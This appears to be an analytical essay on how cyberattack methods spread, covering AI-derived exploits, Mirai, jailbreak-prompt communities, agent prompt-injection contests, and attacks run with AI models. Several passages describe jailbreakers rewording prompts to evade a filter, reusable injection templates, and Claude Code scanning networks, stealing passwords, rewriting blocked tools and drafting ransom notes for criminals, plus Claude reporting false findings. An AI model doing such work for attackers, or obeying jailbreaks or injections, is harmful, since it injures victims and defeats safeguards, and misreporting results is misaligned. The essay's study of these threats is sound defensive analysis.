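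A temporary defence can arrive before a fix. CrowdSec had a rule for blocking PHP2Shell requests in place 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP's own fix. Unlike the fix, which removes the flaws, such a rule protects only servers behind the filter that applies it, and only against requests that it recognises.

### Has AI shortened the step from fix to exploit?

In laboratory tests, AI can greatly shorten the time it takes to turn a software fix into a working attack. Attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. They must then work out how to trigger it and turn a crash into control of the machine, which has usually taken an expert days or weeks.

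Xiao and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's models 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. The models saw the changed code but not the confidential bug reports. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested with its safeguards off, produced two exploits.

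They also tested 21 fixes for the core of Windows, this time without source code. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer, at an average cost of about $2,000. The other models produced none.

These exploits are only parts of an attack. The Firefox tests used the component on its own, so the models didn't have to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. Attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

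The researchers contrast their results with the 59 days between Microsoft's fix and WannaCry. That comparison exaggerates the change, because WannaCry's developers used the leaked NSA exploit instead of deriving their own from the fix.

Evidence from real attacks is much less clear. In late April 2026, a research team published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. Iranian attackers were exploiting it within days, The Decoder reports. AI sped up the discovery, but a short working script for the attack was already available, so the attackers didn't need AI to turn a fix into an exploit. A week later, another researcher arranged a five-day embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag so that Linux distributors could prepare fixes. The embargo ended within hours, when others who had independently found the same type of flaw published it.

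Mosk looked for a wider effect after April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software. The number of flaws these companies disclosed rose by at least two-thirds, and public exploit code for their products rose roughly in proportion. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month.

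If AI were already helping attackers exploit many more newly disclosed flaws, that number should have risen. But the attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, and the data are too sparse to rule out a moderate increase. Mosk also couldn't tell whether exploitation came sooner, because only five of these companies' flaws from the period were first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure.

Attackers had a strong reason to use whatever AI they had on PHP2Shell, because so many websites run PHP. Five days after the fix, CrowdSec still knew of no public exploit that worked reliably on a standard installation. Some attackers evidently had a private one that worked against at least some targets, since CISA confirmed attacks two days later.

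## What do many imitators achieve that a single first user does not?

Imitators reach far more victims than a single skilled group does, and between them they try variants that the group would never have had time for. Most of their attempts fail. A spy agency has good reason to test an exploit on its own equipment and then use it sparingly, because each failure may alert the target. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before it leaked. Imitators mostly experiment in the open, often on real victims, and share what works.

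### How numbers can replace skill

Suppose that each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens to the other attempts. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.01%, a person who makes ten attempts has a 0.1% chance of success. A thousand such people make 10,000 attempts between them, and the chance that at least one works is 63%. An expert with a 10% chance per attempt would do about as well alone, with a 65% chance of success after ten attempts.

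One success may be all the crowd needs, because whoever finds a working method can publish it. Sharing partial results helps too. Suppose the thousand people make their attempts in ten rounds, and what they learn from each other after each round raises *p* by a fifth. By the last round *p* is only about 0.05%, but the chance that at least one person succeeds is 93%, compared with 63% without sharing.

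The formula overstates a crowd's chances when the attempts resemble one another. If the 10,000 attempts are 100 ideas, each copied 100 times, and all copies of an idea succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success drops to 1%. The average number of successes is still one, but usually there are none and occasionally there are 100 at once. Something like this happened with React2Shell, where many early attackers used broken code from the internet.

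Imitators benefit when their targets are similar. If thousands of devices have the same weakness, a method that works on one will work on the rest.

### Mirai before and after its release

Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that its operators used to flood websites with traffic. It took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders by trying factory-set passwords that the owners had never changed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* names its creators as Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, who were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017. Jha, a former Rutgers University student, had repeatedly knocked out the university's network between 2014 and 2016.

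The three were themselves improving on someone else's technique. An earlier program, BASHLITE, had also guessed factory passwords, but from a much shorter list. Mirai used 62 username and password combinations and found devices faster. According to Security Affairs, White wrote the part that searched for devices, Jha wrote the control system, and Norman wrote new exploits.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the botnet's growth by recording its scans of 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning, and within 20 hours it had infected 64,500. In September it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices. On 21 September it attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average attack on that site.

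Up to this point, a small group had done all the work on the program and had improved it steadily. The researchers found 24 versions from August and September, with more passwords, better hiding and a function that removed rival malware.

On 30 September Jha posted Mirai's source code on Hackforums, a hacker forum. The next day KrebsOnSecurity (2016) predicted a flood of attacks from new botnets. By the end of February 2017 Antonakakis and colleagues had identified 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests dozens of operators, although one operator could have run several sets. The researchers also found 48 new password lists. From late September to February, Mirai botnets launched 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, including game servers, telephone companies, political websites and a Russian cooking blog.

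The release clearly multiplied the number of operators, but its effect on the number of hijacked devices is less certain. Colon reports in *Mirai Malware Infections Skyrocket Following Source Code Release* that the network company Level 3 saw infections rise from 213,000 to 493,000 after the release. Antonakakis and colleagues report that the number of infected devices reached 600,000 only briefly, in late November, and had fallen to about 100,000 by February. The new operators largely competed for the same cameras and routers. Their programs removed one another from devices, and Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 control servers.

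The most inventive imitators did not do best either. One botnet added passwords very rapidly but ranked 19th of the 33 by the researchers' measure of size. The top-ranked one showed no sign of development. On 21 October 2016, it carried out the best-known Mirai attack, which disrupted Dyn, a company that directs internet users to websites, and made Twitter and Netflix hard to reach. The attacker was probably aiming at gaming services that relied on Dyn. WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’* reports that prosecutors did not think Mirai's creators were responsible for the attack, since the code was already public.

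The imitators' most important improvement was an exploit for home routers. One variant began using it on 26 November, which produced the brief peak of 600,000. The exploit also caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which soon fixed its customers' routers, and most of the gain disappeared.

The code has lasted much longer than any of these botnets. In *Tracking Mirai variants*, Liu and Wang (2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples. Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (August 2026) describes a new botnet built on Mirai that relays other people's traffic through hijacked devices.

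Operators of newer botnets also copy each other without leaked source code. Those behind a botnet called Kimwolf found a way to reach devices that home networks normally shield from the internet. A security company disclosed the method on 2 January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but by March several rivals were using similar methods, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). That month American, Canadian and German authorities shut down the infrastructure of Kimwolf and three other botnets, which had together infected more than three million devices. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* links one of the four, Aisuru, to the largest flood of 2025, which reached 31.4 terabits per second, 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs.

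### Jailbreak prompts in 2023

A looser crowd worked on getting round ChatGPT's safeguards in the first year after its release. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, the chat service Discord and websites for sharing prompts. Of the 803 accounts, 632 posted only one prompt. Another 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and the busiest account produced 36 in 250 days.

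Most variants died out quickly. The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 groups, 90% of which had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24. New prompts typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the prompt-sharing websites 23 days later. But one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because users had asked each other not to post them publicly, since AI companies might notice them.

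Shen and colleagues then tested prompts from the 11 largest groups on questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the questions with these prompts. It already answered 41% without any jailbreak, including many requests for legal or financial advice. The effect was much larger for questions about illegal activity, where the share rose from 5% to 52%.

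A sample of prompts from the less popular groups succeeded 64% of the time, almost as often as those from the largest groups, so popularity was a poor guide to how well a prompt worked. The crowd was evidently better at producing variants than at picking the best ones.

OpenAI's November 2023 update undid much of this work. The success rate of prompts from the largest groups fell to 10%, well below the rate without a jailbreak. Many of the prompts now made the model refuse even simple arithmetic, so OpenAI had probably added a filter that recognised them. But the filter was easy to evade, as small changes in wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

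### Paying a crowd to attack AI agents

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people win prizes for making AI agents break their rules in simulated tasks. The agents handle invented data, such as medical records or shopping orders, so nobody attacks a real victim. The contests record every attempt, which makes them the best available measure of what a crowd can do.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest held in March and April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, which was held in late 2025 with $40,000 in prizes and was limited to indirect prompt injection.

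| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| AI models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The similar success rates don't show that agents failed to improve, because the contests used different tasks and models. In the second contest, most attacks also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to its user.

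In both contests, every model failed at least some of the time. In the second, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far off the simple formula can be. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, and participants didn't spread their efforts evenly.

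The crowd in the second contest also did not get steadily better with practice. The success rate per attempt stayed about the same throughout for most models, but it jumped for a few when someone found a template that worked in many scenarios with minor changes. Competing for prizes may have discouraged people from sharing such templates. The most widely effective one worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person carried out all 63 of the successful attacks that used it. Three other participants were each the only source of another such template. A large crowd therefore has an advantage partly because it is more likely to include a few people like these.

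A crowd's strongest attacks can be reused, and they succeed far more often than its average attempt. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks from the first contest and replayed them. With ten tries per task, these attacks succeeded on nearly every task against most models, including some outside the contest. At the contest's average success rate of 3.4%, ten independent attempts would have only a 29% chance of succeeding at least once.

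Attacks that beat the strongest models were especially reusable. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks that worked on one of the weakest models succeeded on Opus. An attacker who develops attacks against the hardest target may therefore be able to use them on easier ones with little extra work.

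Real attackers have a harder job than the contestants did. In the second contest, participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. They also risked nothing by failing. Gray Swan passes successful attacks to the models' developers, so the crowd helps the defenders here. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company repeated the contest several times up to August 2026, and that a larger one targets agents as companies actually deploy them.

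### When a crowd does worse than an expert

Some attacks need equipment that few people have, and packaged tools can't replace it the way they can replace an expert's knowledge. Stuxnet's developers probably needed a physical test site, and hobbyists without centrifuges could not have made a useful attempt, no matter how many of them tried.

Cost limits a crowd in a similar way. A success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so if each attempt costs *c*, a success costs an average of *c*/*p*. When *p* is 0.01%, a success costs $10,000 at $1 per attempt and $3 million at $300 per attempt. Typing another prompt into a chatbot costs almost nothing, which is one reason jailbreaking attracted so many amateurs.

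A target that notices failed attempts is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that each failure has a probability *q* of alerting the target, which then shuts the attackers out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

*p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

If *q* is 1%, an expert with a 10% chance per attempt gets in 92% of the time, while a crowd with a 0.01% chance per attempt gets in 1% of the time, however many people join. A spy who wants to break into one particular ministry therefore needs a reliable exploit. Mirai's operators didn't have this problem, because a failed login on one camera didn't make the next one harder to break into.

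Fast fixes also limit what a crowd of imitators can achieve, because they leave less time to try variants. Deutsche Telekom's repairs and OpenAI's update both had this effect. A fix can stop a single group just as thoroughly, but the group may have finished before anyone knows a fix is needed. Crowds do best against weaknesses that nobody can fix quickly, such as default passwords on millions of cheap devices from dozens of manufacturers.

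The two patterns therefore present defenders with different problems:

| | Single skilled group | Crowd of imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | High, sometimes for years | Low, though some members keep their best methods private |
| Reliability | High, because the group can test in advance | Low per attempt (about 3% in the AI agent contests), but much higher for the best variants |
| Cost | High, and one organisation pays it | Low for each person, though the total effort can be enormous |
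| Number of victims | Usually few and carefully chosen | Often thousands (5,046 for Mirai in about five months) |
| Warning time for defenders | Usually none before the first attack | Often days or weeks after a method becomes public (21 days from Mirai's release to the Dyn attack) |

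## Why do some attacks spread while others stay rare?

Most published attack methods never gain as many users as Mirai did. One possible explanation is that attackers' current methods pay better. Another is that attackers want to use the new method but lack the money, skills or organisation to do so. Defenders need to know which explanation applies, because a cheaper tool will win over attackers who thought a method unprofitable, but not a group that would have to reorganise first.

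### When switching pays

Suppose a new method succeeds with probability *p* on any day, brings in a gain *g* when it works and costs *c* a day to run. If the attacker's present method nets *b* a day, switching pays only if

*pg* − *c* > *b*

Suppose a gang nets $800 a day from phishing. A new method costs $300 a day and has a 10% chance each day of bringing in $5,000. It would net $200 a day on average, so the gang ignores it. Then someone sells a ready-made tool that raises the chance to 25% and cuts the cost to $100. The method would now net $1,150 a day on average, so the gang switches.

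Reliability matters more than price in this example. With a 10% chance of success, the method would bring in only $500 a day even if it were free. With a 25% chance, it would net $950 a day at the old cost, which is enough.

Adoption also depends on how well an attacker's current method works. A gang netting only $150 a day from its current method would have adopted the first version without waiting for the tool. Defenders who block a common attack can therefore make an unpopular one worth trying. The same reasoning applies when the gain is something other than money, though a spy would also weigh the risk of discovery.

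The inequality leaves out the one-off cost of switching. If learning the new method costs $10,000, the extra $350 a day takes 29 days to repay it. A gang that expects a fix within two weeks will stay with phishing.

### The work-averse attacker

One-off costs are central to a model by Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*. It describes criminals who attack huge numbers of computers and don't care whose they are. Writing a reliable exploit is expensive, but reusing one costs almost nothing. These criminals therefore keep an old exploit until it no longer earns enough, even when newer flaws are available. In the model, the best time to wait before adding a new exploit is

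*T* = (1/*δ*) log [*C*/*r* − *Mδ*/(*λ* + *δ*)]

Here *C* is the cost of developing the exploit and *r* is the revenue from each infected machine, so *C*/*r* is the number of machines the attacker must infect to recover the cost. *M* is the number of machines that the new exploit can reach and the old one can't. Users fix their machines at rate *λ*, and *δ* measures how much less the attacker values future income than present income. The attacker waits longer as *C*/*r* rises and less as *M* rises, so a second exploit for the same machines is the least attractive kind.

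The researchers tested this on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, collected in 2013. They compared pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. If attackers avoid work, the second attack should usually target the same flaw as the first, less often a flaw in another version of the program, and hardly ever a second flaw in the same version.

The pattern held for browser plug-ins and office programs, but the results for server software were unclear. Internet Explorer appeared to be an exception, which the researchers traced to a single pair of flaws. The exploit for the second flaw was nearly a copy of the exploit for the first, so it took almost no work to write.

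Attackers changed exploits very slowly. A second attack was more likely to target the old flaw than a new one until about 800 days had passed. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

Still, the model explains little more than a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and the records don't identify individual attackers. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern. They think this is unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they couldn't test it. The model doesn't cover spies who pick their targets.

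In the model, attackers lose their reason to wait as the development cost *C* approaches zero. Anthropic's researchers used AI to produce Windows exploits for about $2,000 each, so the long delays in the 2013 data may be a poor guide to the next few years.

### How many flaws do attackers use?

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 fit the work-averse model. The company recorded the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws, equal to about 1.4% of the number published in those six months. But the 495 include flaws from earlier years, so 1.4% isn't the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually exploit.

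The ratio was 2.7% in late 2023, and VulnCheck put it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025. It fell mainly because people published many more flaws. Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a ratio because more organisations can now issue flaw numbers, which raises the published total even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change.

A better test is how many flaws attackers exploit within 31 days of publication. Garrity gives 196 for 2024, 194 for 2025 and roughly 200 for the first half of 2026. The model would predict this result, since there were far more new flaws in 2026 but attackers did not exploit many more of them quickly.

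That may not last. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026, about twice the total for all of 2025, and still put the exploited share at about 1.4%. If the share holds steady while the total doubles, attackers must be exploiting more flaws.

Attackers don't seem to exploit a flaw just because exploit code for it has been published. VulnCheck (2026) found exploits for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, while CyberScoop reports that attackers had used only 422 of that year's flaws. Even if all 422 had published exploit code, attackers would have used only about 4% of the flaws that had such code. Much of the AI-written exploit code was fake or did not work, so it did not help attackers.

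Attackers also concentrate on a few techniques. In *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024) analysed 667 reports on attacks, published from 2008 to 2022. They found that 19 of the 594 techniques in MITRE's catalogue made up 37% of the recorded uses. The most common technique was gathering information about the victim's system, which almost any intruder has to do, so avoiding work doesn't explain all of the concentration.

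Many flaws are in obscure programs or give an attacker very little, so attackers would ignore them even if exploiting them took no effort. A low share of exploited flaws therefore doesn't prove that effort deters attackers.

### Horowitz's theory of capacity

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed the best-known theory of capacity to explain how armies adopt new ways of fighting. In his theory, adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of Horowitz's book, explains that expensive innovations favour rich states, while innovations that require major reorganisation can put those states at a disadvantage. Established organisations have officers whose careers depend on the old methods.

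"Cost" here means money, time and risk. It excludes the difficulty of reorganising, which is a separate explanation. Otherwise, one could explain any failure to adopt a technique by saying that its cost must have been too high.

| Attack | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Likely adopters on Horowitz's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide bombing | Little | Much | Flexible groups, rich or poor |
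| Small armed drones | Little | Little for a few drones, much for thousands | Almost anyone, on a small scale |
| Sarin, a nerve agent | Much | Much | Very few groups |
| Spectre and Rowhammer, two hardware flaws | Moderate, mainly for specialists | Little | States and surveillance vendors |

Horowitz classified only suicide bombing this way. The other entries are rough judgements.

### Suicide bombing

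The Lebanese group Hezbollah launched its first suicide attack in November 1982, and its bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 made the method famous. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, cites an estimate that the materials for one bomb cost $150. Suicide attacks made up 3% of terrorist attacks from 1980 to 2001 but caused almost 48% of the deaths. Most armed groups still never copied Hezbollah, which suggests that money was not the only obstacle.

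Horowitz argues that some groups don't adopt suicide bombing because it requires them to change how they work. They have to find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently and accept the loss of members. The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA all had long experience with other kinds of attack, and none adopted suicide bombing in the 1980s or 1990s.

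Groups also needed knowledge that was easiest to get in person. Before bombing two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, al-Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, despite their religious differences.

Horowitz tested the theory on 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Religious groups up to five years old had a 50% to 60% chance of adopting suicide bombing, compared with 15% for those aged 22. Non-religious groups never had more than a 7.5% chance, and their age made no significant difference. Horowitz thinks religious networks passed on the necessary knowledge.

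Gilli and Gilli's *The spread of military innovations* (2014) disputes this result, partly because Horowitz measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if the group had disbanded long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counts as 23 years old. Their *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) adds that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have chosen suicide bombing because it had become famous, rather than because they were young and flexible.

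They also object that Horowitz assumes every group wanted to use suicide bombing, and so treats unwillingness as inability. They argue that groups adopt it when a well-armed enemy makes ordinary attacks difficult. When they controlled for the number of armoured vehicles the enemy had, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of tanks is a poor measure of how hard those targets are to reach.

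*Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* offers a third explanation, that groups in collectivist cultures find it easier to recruit attackers.

Most groups did not adopt suicide bombing even though it is cheap, and capacity explains this better than the price of a bomb does. But a broader version of the cost explanation, which compares suicide bombing with a group's other options, also fits some cases. The IRA and ETA could already set off bombs from a distance without losing anyone, so they had less to gain by switching. The explanation fits Hezbollah and al-Qaeda less well, because both adopted suicide bombing when they were relatively strong and had other options.

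### Small armed drones

In 2016 and 2017 the Islamic State used consumer drones to drop grenades on Iraqi troops around Mosul. Mexican drug cartels were using explosive drones by 2021. Russia and Ukraine have since mass-produced them, and Ukraine alone made more than a million in 2024.

Cost is a good predictor of which attacks spread. A small drone costs a few hundred dollars, while a guided anti-tank missile can cost more than $100,000. Hobbyists and film-makers had already created a market for drones that a beginner could fly, so armed groups could buy most of the weapon ready-made. A War on the Rocks review of Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *Power to the People* attributes the earlier spread of dynamite to a similar combination of low cost and high utility.

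Cost explains less well who adopted drones first. Rich armies could easily have afforded small armed drones in 2016, yet the Islamic State used them on a large scale years before most of those armies did. Horowitz's theory would predict this, since the armies had procurement rules and units built around other weapons. Gilli and Gilli, who reject the theory for suicide bombing, accept that organisational problems have slowed the spread of drone warfare. Using thousands of drones a day requires workshops, trained pilots and ways to overcome radio jamming, and Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for this in 2024. But most rich armies weren't fighting a war that required such drones, so lack of motive may explain their delay just as well.

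Attacks with armed drones are rare in peaceful countries, where few drone owners have anything to gain from one. A lack of capacity can't explain the rarity, because millions of people in these countries own a drone and know how to fly it.

### Sarin

German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and several states later made it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the only non-state group known to have made it and killed people with it on any scale. The cult killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and thousands more needed treatment.

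Aum's subway attack was widely publicized, but no other group has carried out a comparable sarin attack in more than 30 years. One reason is cost. Aum spent millions of dollars and several years on its chemical weapons, and the attack still killed far fewer people than its leaders had hoped. By comparison, ten ordinary bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people in 2004.

Limited capacity is another reason to expect chemical attacks to stay rare. Aum had trained scientists, a lot of money and property where it could work with little police interference, yet it couldn't reliably make sarin in the quantities it wanted. Few groups have any of these advantages. The Islamic State, which controlled territory, used chlorine and mustard agent in Iraq and Syria but relied far more on guns and bombs.

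The two explanations make the same prediction about imitators, so the sarin case can't show which is better. Cost doesn't explain why Aum itself chose sarin. A group comparing methods by deaths per dollar would have chosen explosives, but Aum's leader was preoccupied with the end of the world and fascinated by poison gas. Horowitz's theory fits Aum a little better, because Aum was a young group with an all-powerful leader and no established way of fighting. Neither theory explains much about what attracts a group to a method in the first place.

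### Spectre and Rowhammer

Spectre, which researchers announced in January 2018, affects almost all modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work slightly changes how quickly it can fetch certain data. A malicious program can measure those differences and infer information it has no permission to read, such as a password.

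Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips. Reading the same rows many thousands of times in quick succession can change data in neighbouring rows. Researchers described the problem in 2014 after finding it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year a team at Google used it to take control of a computer running Linux.

Researchers have published many variants of both attacks, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker used either against a real victim. In 2021 someone uploaded a working Spectre exploit for Linux to VirusTotal. It apparently came from a commercial product for penetration testers, so a ready-made exploit wasn't enough to make the attack common.

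Criminals have little reason to use either attack because they have easier ways to steal data. Both attacks usually require the attacker to be running code on the victim's machine already, and malware there can often just copy the saved passwords. Spectre can also be very slow. In NetSpectre, a 2018 demonstration that worked over a network, the basic version extracted 15 bits of data an hour. At that rate, stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take 17 hours, provided the attacker knew where to look, while a phishing email might get a password in minutes.

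Academic researchers are rewarded for showing that an attack is possible, whether or not it would be profitable. This applies to much of the research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an AI model misjudge them.

If the public record is complete, states haven't used these attacks, and Horowitz's theory is a poor explanation of why. University teams have built them, so intelligence agencies and surveillance vendors certainly could too, without reorganising. The attacks would also be worth far more to them than to a criminal. A spy could rent space on the same cloud server as a target and try to read the target's data without breaking into its system. The effort required can explain why states haven't done this only if they have easier ways to get the same data, which outsiders can't check.

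### Never used, or never caught?

The public record of attacks may be incomplete. The researchers who announced Spectre warned that an attack would leave no trace in ordinary log files, and a failed Rowhammer attack can look like a faulty memory chip. Official lists often omit even ordinary flaws that attackers have exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

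The lack of public reports of Spectre attacks is stronger evidence against many attacks than against a few. If each hacking campaign has only a 5% chance of becoming public, a single campaign will stay hidden 95% of the time, but the chance that 100 campaigns will all stay hidden is 0.6%. The lack of reports is therefore consistent with a few secret uses by intelligence agencies, but not with routine use by criminals.

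This calculation assumes that each campaign has its own chance of discovery. If no defender can detect the attack, 100 campaigns could stay hidden as easily as one. But criminals who used Spectre routinely would leave evidence away from their victims' machines, such as adverts for tools, leaked manuals and testimony in court.

The objection hardly applies to bombings and drone strikes, which nobody can overlook. It matters most for quiet attacks that suit spies, where Horowitz's theory seems to fail. If a state turns out to have used Spectre for years, the theory was right about who could adopt it, and cost still better explains why criminals didn't.

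## Who was first to use AI to carry out attacks?

Neither states nor criminals were clearly first. In June 2025 a Russian state group was using malware that got its commands from an AI model. In July a criminal used an AI agent to break into organisations and extort them, and by September a Chinese state group was also using agents. These cases are weeks or months apart, whereas states began using ransomware 27 years after criminals did.

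Attackers had used chatbots as assistants for longer. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a forum user advertising a chatbot for criminals in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and coding. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* describes groups from the same four countries using Google's Gemini models in early 2025, mostly without gaining new offensive abilities. It is hard to say who was first, because asking a chatbot for help leaves no trace on a victim's computer. In the cases from mid-2025 onwards, a model usually took part in the attack itself.

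### Malware that gets its commands from a model

The Russian group was APT28, which had also tried ClickFix, and it was again targeting Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the program PROMPTSTEAL and describes it as the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in live operations.

PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it sent two requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely available Chinese model, through the hosting service Hugging Face. The first was for Windows commands to list the computer's hardware, running programs and network details, and the second was for commands to copy the victim's documents into one folder. PROMPTSTEAL ran the returned commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

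The AI's part was small. APT28's programmers wrote both requests in advance, and they could easily have written the commands too. People also chose the targets and delivered the malware. Using a model may have made the malware harder to recognise, since the commands could vary from one victim to the next. But it made the malware depend on an outside service and on access keys that APT28 had probably stolen.

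Google listed four other programs with unusual AI features in 2025, two of them experimental. One of the experiments, PROMPTFLUX, could use Gemini to rewrite its own code, but it was unfinished and could not yet compromise a device. Its file names suggest that its maker wanted money. QUIETVAULT, which searched victims' machines using their own AI tools, had been used in real attacks, but Google didn't name the attacker in its list.

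### A criminal with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* dates the campaign to July. Anthropic tracks the operation as GTG-2002.

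Claude Code did much of the technical work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, found the most important servers on the networks it entered, and collected passwords. When antivirus software blocked a hacking tool, it wrote new versions. It then sorted the stolen records, used victims' financial data to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000 in bitcoin. The criminal relied on threatening to publish the stolen records and didn't encrypt anything.

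The person set the goal, supplied login details for some networks and gave the agent a file of preferred attack methods, with a checklist for each new network. Anthropic says this file was only a guide, and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take.

Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team. The attacker targeted 17 organisations in a month, which supports that conclusion, although Anthropic does not say how many paid. The case is weaker evidence that AI can replace skill, because whoever wrote the instructions seems to have already known how to break into a company.

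### The Chinese campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected another campaign, in which the attackers used Claude Code. It disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

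The group had built a system that divided an intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from scanning to exploitation and what to steal.

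The 80% to 90% figure measures the amount of work rather than its importance, and people still controlled the campaign. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

Hughes and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the AI mainly coordinated common open-source hacking tools and didn't invent new methods. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. A few successes out of 30 is a modest result for a criminal but may be more than a spy needs.

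### A zero-day in criminal hands

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that several prominent criminals were planning a mass attack with the zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code from a phone.

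The flaw was an exception the developer had written into the login check. Automated flaw-finding programs mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they easily miss this kind of mistake. A language model can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have intended.

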